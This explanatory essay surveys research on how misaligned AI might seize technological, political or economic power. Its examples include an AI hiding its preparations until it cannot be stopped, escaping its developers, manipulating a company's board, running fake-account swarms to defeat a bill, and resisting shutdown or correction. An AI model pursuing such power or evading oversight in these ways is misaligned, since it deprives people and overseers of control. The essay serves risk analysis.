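# How AI systems could gain technological, political and economic power, and why it matters for risk

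## What power is, and the three kinds an AI could gain

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether an AI system could gain power of its own, as governments and large companies do, and what would happen to people if it did. They worry about systems that pursue goals, because such a system might find power useful whatever its goals were, and might seek power that nobody meant it to have. Researchers disagree about how it would get that power and which kind it would gain first. The disagreement matters in practice because a government that expects a secret weapon will protect different things from one that expects AI to take over company boards gradually.

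An AI system that runs a materials laboratory might discover a much cheaper way to make computer chips, using a process so intricate that no engineer could operate it without the system. Anyone who wanted the chips would then have to keep the system running. To defeat a bill that would limit data centres, another system might write to legislators under thousands of invented names, feed stories to journalists and draft amendments for overworked staff. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists more data centres among the political goals a persuasive AI might pursue, along with lighter regulation of AI, faster progress in robotics and a greater concentration of power.

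Finally, an AI assistant might supply all the papers for a large firm's board, choosing which figures the directors see and which options they discuss. It would have no seat or vote, but after a few years the directors might rarely decide anything it hadn't recommended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, 2022) describes a similar path, in which assistants manipulate their users' emotions, give them slanted information and take on more and more decisions until the assistants effectively control large corporations.

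The chip process would give an AI system technological power, the campaign political power, and the board papers economic power.

### What counts as power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defined power roughly as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives" in a particular environment. Money is a clear example, since it helps a charity, a drug cartel and a stamp collector alike. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopted this definition and added technologies with many uses, such as those for computing and generating energy. What counts as power depends on the environment. A share certificate is worth nothing on a desert island, and the skills that bring influence today may bring much less in an economy full of AI.

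Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use an older definition from the sociologist Max Weber, which says that an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. An AI system that built a data centre in an empty desert would gain power in Carlsmith's sense, but not necessarily in Weber's, because it wouldn't have prevailed over anyone. Other gains come at someone's expense. Ngo gives the example of military power, where one side's advantage is the other side's weakness. Carlsmith's definition is more useful for asking what an AI system would try to get, while Weber's is more useful for asking whether people should mind.

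An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human help. Carlsmith has in mind the kind of planning a person does for a trip from New York to San Francisco, in which the agent uses a picture of how the world works to choose actions that lead to its goal. A thermostat doesn't plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, does plan, but its picture of the world covers only the game, so it could never work out that money or extra computers would help it win. Carlsmith's argument concerns agents whose picture is broad enough to include facts like that.

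A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Ngo recounts an early example in which researchers trained a simulated robot to grab a ball with a claw, rewarding it when human judges watching through a camera thought it had succeeded. The robot learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball. On a larger scale, a system trained to make profitable trades might learn to manipulate markets illegally. Carlsmith stresses that a capable agent with the wrong goals might try to stop people from correcting it, unlike an ordinary failure such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist.

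We can expect such an agent to want power because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of the thesis in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it no longer works, so it has a reason to keep itself working. Ngo's list of convergent means also includes earning money, winning other agents over by manipulation or alliance, and preventing anyone from altering the agent's goals. Mathematicians have proved versions of the thesis for idealised agents.

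Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power that a system's developers and users did not intend it to have. A trading program would be seeking power in this sense if it moved some of its owner's profit into an account of its own, but not if it only earned money for its owner as instructed.

If power means whatever is useful for many goals, it follows from the definition that agents with many different goals would find it useful. The definition leaves open whether the useful things are ones that people need and would miss.

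### Control of resources, robust plans and usefulness for many goals

Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argued in *Robustness and Resource Control* that the usual case for worrying about AI relies on an ambiguity in the word "power", which can mean at least three things.

Power can mean control over resources that matter to people, which is the ability to hand them out, withhold them or direct their use. Resources here include other people's decisions and movements. The President of the United States has a great deal of this power, as do the Federal Reserve and the head of a major corporation. An AI that controlled all the iron on Earth would have power over humanity's fate, but an AI that controlled one of Jupiter's moons would not, though the moon might be valuable for the AI's own purposes.

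Power can also mean robustness, or being in a position to reach a goal even if things go wrong. Levinstein and Rushing imagine two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That traveller is more powerful because they can still get to the airport after a breakdown. Chess players similarly take control of the centre of the board long before they know how the game will end. What makes a plan robust depends on the goal and on the agent's other abilities. Money does little for someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and owning a car will not get someone to work on time if they cannot drive.

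The remaining notion is usefulness for a wide range of goals, and Carlsmith's definition comes closest to it. This notion helps an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants to predict what it will do. For example, the observer might predict that the agent will seek money, because so many goals need it. But the AI itself would have no reason to care about an outsider's predictions. It would care about its own goal and what might get in the way.

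Only control of resources threatens people directly. By definition, it involves the things they live on and the choices they make, so an AI with enough of it could decide whether they survive. A robust plan may not affect anything people need, and Levinstein and Rushing doubt we can safely assume that an AI that seeks robust plans will also seek control of resources. They observe that a great mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but might not give up a large part of her life to get rich. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president.

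Levinstein and Rushing apply the same reasoning to an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. They suggest that it might do better to ensure a healthy economy that keeps producing and improving chips than to seize the world's chip factories, as it does in the familiar story. It might even seed the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to do the calculation, since these could survive disasters that would destroy a computer. Neither alternative is entirely comforting. For example, an AI with a strong interest in a healthy chip industry could also care a great deal about who runs that industry.

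Levinstein and Rushing accept that taking over could sometimes be the best plan available, for instance if the AI saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a raw material that they also need. A misaligned system could plausibly see people as a threat. Ngo argues that people would use whatever power they had to switch such a system off or correct it, which gives it a reason to take that power away. In the airport example, this is like someone taking the keys to the bus to stop the traveller from flying, so a robust plan has to deal with that person. The AI could deal with people by hiding or bargaining, so it would not necessarily seize resources. But the comparison with the mathematician is too favourable to a misaligned AI, since nobody is trying to stop her from proving theorems.

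Levinstein and Rushing end up agnostic. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced general AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

### Three kinds, and eleven ways to get them

The three kinds of power all give control over what people need, but they come from different sources. Technological power comes from discoveries, inventions, computing and command of machines and software. Political or cultural power comes from shaping people's beliefs, votes, laws and officials' decisions. Economic power comes from owning or directing money, firms, labour and trade.

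Carlsmith lists eleven mechanisms that could help a misaligned system gain power, partly to show how many obstacles it would meet, since seeking power is a long way from getting it. He does not divide them into these three kinds of power, so the table sorts them by the kind each mainly involves.

| Mechanism | What a system might do, and what could hold it back | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | Improve its abilities or gain new ones; this may take computing, data and slow trial and error | Technological |
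| Secrecy | Work behind a shell company or pose as a human; large projects are hard to hide | None of the three |
| Hacking | Break into computers to take money, data or machines; success depends on the defences of the day | Technological, often as a step to economic |
| Compute | Buy, rent, steal or make computing power, then run more copies of itself; a chip factory costs billions of dollars | Technological |
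| Financial resources | Steal, invest, sell goods and services, or win over rich people | Economic |
| Automated infrastructure | Direct factories, laboratories, vehicles, drones or power grids that need few human workers | Technological, with an economic side |
| Human labour | Pay, promise, persuade or threaten people so that they work for it | Economic or political |
| Social influence | Lobby, steer public debate, capture regulators, or back candidates and dictators | Political or cultural |
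| Technology development | Invent better hardware, manufacturing or weapons; some research needs laboratories and staff | Technological |
| Coordination | Share information and act together across many copies | None of the three |
| Destructive capacity | Use or threaten to use weapons; attack supplies of food, water or energy | Technological by origin, but a poor fit |

Secrecy and coordination fit the three kinds of power least well, because neither is a source of power in the way that money is. Secrecy keeps others from interfering while a system gains power of any kind, and coordination lets a thousand copies get more out of what they already have. A criminal gang needs both, but would still have little money or influence if it had nothing else.

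Human labour is also hard to classify, because the kind of power involved depends on how the AI obtains it. An AI that pays a technician to plug in a server is using economic power, but if it persuades the technician that the cause is just, it is using cultural power. Hacking raises a similar problem because it is a technical feat that may bring in money. Capability enhancement is the only gain in the list that occurs inside the system rather than out in the world. It counts as technological here because it depends so heavily on computing and AI research.

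That leaves destructive capacity, which raises the question of where armies go.

### Mann's four sources and the place of military force

In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann explained the history of societies through four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Roughly, ideological power rests on beliefs, norms and rituals, economic power on production and exchange, military power on organised violence, and political power on a state's authority over its territory.

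Economic power is much the same in both schemes. The three-part scheme combines Mann's ideological and political sources, which obscures the difference between a preacher who may influence millions without holding office and a tax inspector who has authority even if nobody admires him. They are combined here because an AI system would probably pursue both kinds of power through persuasion, whether of a crowd of voters or a single minister. Mann's four sources don't include technology. It is listed separately here because an AI might make inventions itself, whereas a king or a company has to employ people who can.

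Other writers on AI have treated physical force as a separate kind of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which cites Mann, lists five forms of power: economic, authoritative, physical, and two that concern information, one covering knowledge and the other stories and media. Physical power in this list covers armies, police and control over critical infrastructure. Stead and Hobbs also list military power separately, alongside political, economic, technological and epistemic power (control over facts and knowledge).

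Military force can fall under any of the three kinds of power, depending on where command over it comes from. If an AI designs a weapon or controls a fleet of drones, its power is technological. If it can get orders given to human soldiers and obeyed, its power is political, because an army fights only as long as its soldiers accept the orders. If it pays hired guards, its power is economic. On this view, automating armies turns force from political power into technological power and removes a safeguard, because human soldiers can refuse to fire. Stead and Hobbs similarly point out that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them, and that loyal AI systems could make such people unnecessary.

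A drawback of the three-part scheme is that it splits force across its categories instead of listing it separately, even though violence, or the threat of it, can settle a contest that money and argument have not. Carlsmith regards widespread destruction and coercion as one salient way humanity could be disempowered, meaning that people lose control over their own lives or over the course of society. He adds that a system could also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want.

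The distinction between kinds of power matters because one kind can't always be easily converted into another. Some conversion happens all the time, as when a rich donor pays for a candidate's campaign. But the head of a spy agency may have enormous influence over a government and still live on a civil servant's salary, unknown to the public. Similarly, an AI with a brilliant invention could lack money or allies in the legislature.

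### Who takes power, who gives it and who holds it

AI systems could seize power, or people could hand it to them. Ngo describes one kind of seizure, in which AI systems design weapons better than any that people have, use hacking or persuasion to get into factories that could make them, and then use the weapons for extortion or attack. Ngo also mentions companies and governments that gradually cede control to become more efficient and keep up with competitors.

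Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain why people might hand power to AI systems. Suppose scientists engineer chimpanzees cleverer than any human, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps can design vaccines and devise business, political and military strategies. They do not care about helping people, and would seize power if it got them more food. When a pandemic breaks out, the pressure to use them is immense. Some candidates use them to win senate races, and candidates who hold back lose. Because people keep coming to them, the chimps gain influence over the outside world without having to break out of the laboratory.

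Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control through many small handovers of work and decisions to AI, without anyone or anything seizing power. It need not involve power-seeking. For example, suppose a firm's managers knowingly let an AI system set prices, then choose suppliers, then hire staff. The system has only the powers they meant to give it, but they may eventually be unable to run the firm without it.

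The assistant in the boardroom falls somewhere in between. The directors trusted it freely, but if it earned that trust by slanting the figures, it took power they did not mean to give. A reasonable test is whether people would still have handed over the power if they had known what the system was doing with it. Outsiders would often struggle to apply this test, and the directors might too.

It also matters whether the AI holds the power or people hold it through the AI. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper on general AI capable of dominating humanity, presents this as a dilemma. If such a system is misaligned, it may disempower people in pursuit of its own goals. If it is aligned, it does what the people in charge of it want, which gives them more power than any earlier technology could have. They might use it to take control covertly, or to manipulate a population into accepting them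 as leaders. Making AI obedient therefore removes the first danger but increases the second, unless something else prevents it.

Stead and Hobbs are concerned with power held by people, and they point out that a few companies already control the means to it. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. These figures show that companies have economic and technological power, but not that any AI system has power of its own. A company's profits from AI don't show that either, as long as its managers can give the system different instructions or switch it off.

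Power held by a person and power held by an AI system can mix. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the possibility that an AI system outside human control could persuade a dictator to act in ways that further its goals, and offer technological or political advantages in return. The dictator would still command the police and sign the decrees, but the AI's goals would partly determine what the decrees said.

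## The view that technology would come first

The best-known account of how an AI system could take power is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people at almost every kind of thinking. In Bostrom's account, an AI becomes good at AI research, uses that skill to improve its other skills, and then takes power by developing technology that nobody else can match.

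Bostrom lists six abilities that would help a system take control of the world and calls them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, explains how each is useful. Intelligence amplification improves the system's own mind. Strategising helps it achieve distant goals despite opposition, and social manipulation wins it human support. Hacking lets it take over computers and steal money. Technology research could give it military force or surveillance, and economic productivity could pay for the rest.

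Some of these abilities bring political or economic power, but Bostrom still puts technology first because a system with the first ability could give itself the other five. Members of the reading group replied that a system could also start with a different ability. One that was very good at manipulating people, for example, might persuade human researchers to improve it.

In Bostrom's scenario, an AI improves itself until it is far more capable than its makers, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. By then it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world if it chose to. Whether anyone gets such a lead depends on how fast AI improves. Competing technology projects are often months or a few years apart. If AI took decades to go from human level to far beyond it, rivals would have time to catch up, but if it took weeks,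 the leader could complete that transition before the runner-up had started it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI through training, without designing its parts, and so cannot choose what it ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy in them. A superintelligent AI whose goals differed that much from what it was trained for would, they argue, compete with people for matter and energy, and they think it would win. They can't say how, but they compare the situation to a beginner playing the best chess program, who can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing.

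In the book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and relies for a while on money, computers and human helpers before it has any extraordinary technology. So "technology first" is a claim about which power would be decisive, and it allows for some theft and persuasion early on.

The chess comparison leaves out the fact that both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with only a king would lose to a careful beginner. An AI would start with no property or body, on computers that people can switch off. The view therefore depends on the AI gaining resources quickly, which requires fast feedback in AI research, few physical bottlenecks and no rival close behind.

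### How AI could speed up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which then builds better systems that add to it further. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

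Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which could stop the loop. Chan and colleagues model the two effects together. If A is the quality of AI software, and AI does all the research, then A grows at a percentage rate proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, where λ measures how much progress rises with the number of researchers and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last, and if it is smaller, each doubling takes longer.

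Estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

That result is fragile. In two of the three areas, the plausible values include some at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. And a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, while economists usually assume that it less than doubles progress because researchers duplicate each other's work.

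The model also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Greater efficiency alone can speed up research only so much, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. If people still did one task in ten, and that task took a tenth of the total time, research would go only ten times faster even if AI did the other nine instantly.

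Experiments may be another obstacle because they also need computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow that much.

The speed of AI self-improvement also depends on how long each cycle takes, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the generation time in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many models treat improvement as continuous, and in some of them capability approaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In one toy model, AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second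 takes one, and the infinite series ends after four years. Real training runs can take three months or more, and any minimum cycle length above zero rules out infinite growth in a finite time.

A fixed generation time doesn't rule out an explosion in the ordinary sense, because growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a big enough improvement. Progress would then come in large jumps from one model to the next, and Ord notes that this would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

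AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues, citing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to speed up progress without more chips or people. They think newer systems are probably getting close to that point.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

An AI might not need to be cleverer than people if there were enough copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has just trained the first human-level system has enough to run a great many copies.

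Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. That number was over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

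Current training runs are much smaller. The research institute Epoch AI puts the largest known one, for the model Grok 4, at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that running a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Chan and colleagues count a day of a human researcher's work as 500,000 tokens. At 300 billion operations per token, a day's work takes 1.5×10<sup>17</sup> operations.

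Larger models take more computation to run as well as to train. Forum posts offer rough guesses for Anthropic's Mythos models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3×10<sup>27</sup> operations for training, and a comment on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests a size that implies about 1.6 trillion operations per token.

| | Training (operations) | One copy | Copies that could work for a year |
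|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second | About 300 million |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5's running cost | 5×10<sup>26</sup> | 1.5×10<sup>17</sup> operations per human workday | About 9 million |
| Forum guesses for Mythos | 1.3×10<sup>27</sup> | 8×10<sup>17</sup> operations per human workday | About 4.5 million |

The lower rows assume that each copy does one human workday's work every day of the year. If the training run lasted three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once, but only for three months. The estimate also assumes, generously, that chips do as much useful calculation when running a model as when training it. The weakest figure is the number of tokens in a day's work. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates for it, the 9 million could be anywhere from about 300,000 to nearly 60 million. Chan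 and colleagues instead start from all the computing power OpenAI has for running models and estimate about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

Nine million AI workers would far outnumber human AI researchers, since the leading companies employ only thousands. But they would equal only about 0.2% of the world's working-age population, far too few for the scenario Karnofsky feared, in which AIs outnumber humans. Present figures therefore support a rapid speed-up in AI research better than a takeover by force of numbers.

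That could change quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued for two more years, the budget for 9 million copies would pay for about 1.5 billion. All of this depends on a system that can do anything a remote worker can, and current models still fail at many such tasks. To threaten anyone, the copies would also have to work together towards a goal their owners did not choose.

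### More computing, new technology and close rivals

Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money and rent more computers, perhaps through human allies or by posing as ordinary customers. Plenty of computers would be available to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half.

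With enough computing power, the AI copies could turn to other kinds of research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes feedback loops in chip technology and chip production as well as software, in which AI would design better chips and eventually build the factories that make them. Some people who hold the technology-first view hope for, or fear, machines that build things atom by atom. A small machine that could make larger ones would let its owner do without most of today's mines, factories and suppliers. Nobody has built one, and how hard it would be is among the largest unknowns in the argument.

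A new weapon or manufacturing method gives a decisive strategic advantage only if rivals can't soon copy it or defend against it. The leading developers have similar amounts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's AI laboratory 1 million. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

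An explosion could widen a small lead, however. If progress became ten times as fast, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Its rivals might have their own explosions soon after, but for those three months they would face a much more capable opponent. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one this way, but add that the balance could hold if the technology spread to others.

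A company's lead over its competitors is also different from an AI system's lead over the company. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI must escape or deceive its owners as well as outpace their rivals. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require a single leader. He argues that a balance of power among companies and governments would give people little protection if the AI systems on every side cooperated against them. Instead of a large lead, his scenario requires systems from competing companies to cooperate, which is also a demanding condition.

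### Laboratories, factories and time

Inventions have to work in the physical world, where an AI would face the obstacles Carlsmith lists, such as slow trial and error and the difficulty of hiding large projects. A batch of advanced chips takes months to pass through a factory, no matter how clever the designer is, and the factory's machines come from a few suppliers who know their customers. An AI that tried to build such a factory in secret would have to deceive many people for years.

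One reply is that a better scientist needs fewer experiments. An AI might get more from existing data and simulate much of what people now test by hand. This is plausible in fields where theory is reliable and feedback is quick, and AI has already made rapid progress in mathematics and in finding software flaws. It is less convincing in biology, where Chan and colleagues expect progress to depend on slower, noisier feedback from the real world. They accept that even systems more capable than people at everything might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

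A stronger reply, from Karnofsky, is that the AI may not need to hide its laboratories. People would build them for profit, put AI in charge of the equipment, and not be alarmed by a factory that did what its owners expected. The AI could behave well for years while its numbers and responsibilities grew. Being able to see the laboratories would help only if people could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

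This reply leaves the danger in place but weakens the technology-first view considerably. An AI that gets its laboratories from investors and its permits from officials already depends on economic and political power, even if its last step to taking control is technological. The view is most plausible for hacking and other work done entirely on computers, because an AI doesn't need anyone to build it a factory for that work.

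Carlsmith's case for concern relies less than Bostrom's on sudden jumps in ability or on one actor dominating the world. Someone can therefore doubt that an AI would first develop powerful technology in secret and still take the risk seriously. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

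### Would an AI build a stronger successor?

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans questions whether an AI would want an explosion at all. He takes Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and might turn everything on Earth into them, and places it in a "jungle" economy, where the stronger can take everything from the weaker. The AI starts with no strength. If gaining strength always brings in more than it uses up, the AI keeps gaining it until it can take everything from everyone.

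Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI now has the same problem as its human makers, because a power-gathering AI would be stronger than it, would want resources for its own purpose, and would have no reason to hand any over. The paperclip AI leaves the power-gathering AI off, since switching it on would mean no paperclips instead of at least some. It still switches on research AIs, which can't seize anything, and gets its materials by trading with people.

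The AI might try giving its successor a better goal, such as gathering resources and then handing them over. Gans doubts this would work, because the successor could never be certain it had finished and so would have a reason to stay switched on and gather more. People who think humans can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend have reason to take this argument seriously, because the harder that problem is, the riskier it is for an AI with its own goals to build something stronger than itself.

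Gans acknowledges that his model's weak point is its assumption that improving an AI creates a separate agent. If an AI can become more capable while keeping its goals, the danger returns. An AI could also gain power by copying itself. Karnofsky's millions of workers could all be copies of one AI with the same goals, and a thousand copies can do far more than one without anyone designing a successor. Gans's jungle model can't represent copies working together because it doesn't allow weaker agents to combine their strength.

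The AI is also not alone in deciding whether stronger systems get built. Companies are already racing to build them, and may replace an AI that refuses to help. An AI that expects to be replaced might prefer a successor that shares some of its goals to one that shares none. Chan and colleagues have a similar worry, that misaligned systems helping to train the next generation will deliberately corrupt it. Gans's argument gives an AI in this position a reason to be cautious about what it creates, but much less reason to leave the work to others.

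## The view that influence over people would come first

The main rival to the technology-first view starts from an AI's dependence on people. An AI has no hands, and in most countries it can't own property, sign a contract or vote. But it can talk to people who can act for it.

In Carlsmith's examples, an AI with social influence might block laws that would require companies to monitor it, steer research toward machines it could later use, or sow mistrust so that institutions react more slowly. An AI might also have reason to seek political power before money. Banks can freeze its accounts and courts can close its shell companies, but with enough allies in government it could influence the laws that banks and courts apply.

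This case supports the view less than it seems to, because an AI could steal money and hire people without changing anyone's political views. Political power would come first only if the AI's influence lasted and reached the people who make important decisions.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an early and openly speculative version of the view, asks whether AI could take over through persuasion without general intelligence or goals of its own. It quotes a prediction of systems that, given any conclusion and audience, produce the arguments for that conclusion that the audience would find most convincing. If such systems existed, taking any argument at face value would be risky. An AI that did have goals could seek influence by persuading the public, lobbying, advising officials or shaping culture.

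### Mass persuasion and fake accounts

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that pose as ordinary people online. The agents in a swarm keep the same identities and memories over time, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human oversight.

Suppose an AI wants to defeat a bill that would limit data centres. It sets up thousands of accounts and has them chat about football and gardening for a few months. It maps who follows whom, finds communities with some reason to care about the bill, and joins them. Its accounts talk to people in a town short of work about construction jobs, and to pensioners about share prices. The AI tries many wordings, keeps the ones that get replies, and has its accounts like each other's posts. Readers take the accounts for unconnected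 strangers who agree, and conclude that most people oppose the bill. Legislators conclude the same and drop the bill.

Apparent agreement can change real opinions because, as Schroeder and colleagues argue, people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. This habit usually serves people well. A crowd's judgement can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently, and a thousand accounts run by one system express only one opinion.

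Earlier campaigns of this kind achieved little. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed operation, ran many fake Twitter accounts. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human operators. But people's attention is limited, so a swarm would still have to compete for it with everything else online, including rival swarms.

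*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the components of such swarms were emerging but nobody had shown that fully autonomous ones were in wide use. People who use AI to manage many accounts are more common, and in those cases the people gain the influence rather than the AI.

A swarm needs accounts that pass as human for long enough to build an audience. Platforms can search for accounts that act alike too often to be independent, but a swarm can vary its timing and style. Platforms can also require proof that a person is behind each account. That makes a swarm more expensive to run, but it endangers dissidents who need anonymity, and attackers can still hijack verified accounts. Platforms also have mixed motives, because fake activity can raise the engagement figures that attract advertisers.

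Distrust may be a better defence. If readers assume that strangers online are machines, they may listen only to established news outlets and people they already know of, and a swarm would lose its audience. General distrust would help an attacker who only wants to discredit courts or election officials, but it would be less useful to an AI that needs people to believe a specific claim, such as that the data centre bill is a mistake.

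### Lobbying

A lobbyist can ignore most of the public and focus on the few people who write a law, but must first find the bills that matter. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had an OpenAI model judge whether bills in Congress affected particular companies, then draft letters asking the bills' sponsors for changes. The model did better than guessing "irrelevant" every time, which its predecessor had not. The result was modest, but the model is now several generations old.

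The next step is to find the right wording. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2023) were concerned about "microlegislation", small changes to a law that legislators may not notice but that greatly benefit someone. For example, a clause exempting any site "already under development" might make a limit on data centres almost meaningless. The Washington Times (2023) quotes their estimate that a well-paid team of lobbyists needs days or weeks to generate and analyse such changes, while AI could do it almost instantly for any number of bills.

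AI-written text can enter a law without any change in procedure. It takes only one legislator or assistant who drafts with AI, as *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) points out. Congressional staff already draft with Claude and ChatGPT, and Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) reports that outside advocacy groups also use AI to write legislation. *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* (McQue) describes a reported plan by the Trump administration to draft transport regulations with Google's Gemini. An AI that officials ask to draft laws or regulations wouldn't need to lobby anyone to influence the text.

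Other people still have to review the drafts. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that the lawyers who prepare bills for the House of Representatives have had this problem, which also means that someone is reading the drafts closely. Courts are a further check, and former federal officials quoted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) warn that judges may overturn rules made with AI. Both checks are more likely to catch bad drafting than a well-drafted clause that secretly benefits someone.

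A lobbyist also has to show that the public cares. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing emails sent through a company that advertises an AI-powered platform. The authority usually receives only a handful of comments on a proposal. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages.

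It is unclear whether the emails decided the vote, or how much of their text AI wrote. Insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The case shows a weakness that an AI could exploit, but a human consultant ran this campaign.

Faking a large number of comments could be easier still. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's site for comments on proposed rules, could state that it represented up to 999,999 people. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test in which one proposal's count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had actually received about 164,000.

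The government has since removed the question from the form. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that federal agencies don't have to consider the number of comments anyway, because the substance of each distinct argument is what matters legally. This protects agencies from large numbers of identical letters, but gives them less protection from an AI that writes thousands of different letters, each with an argument that staff have to read.

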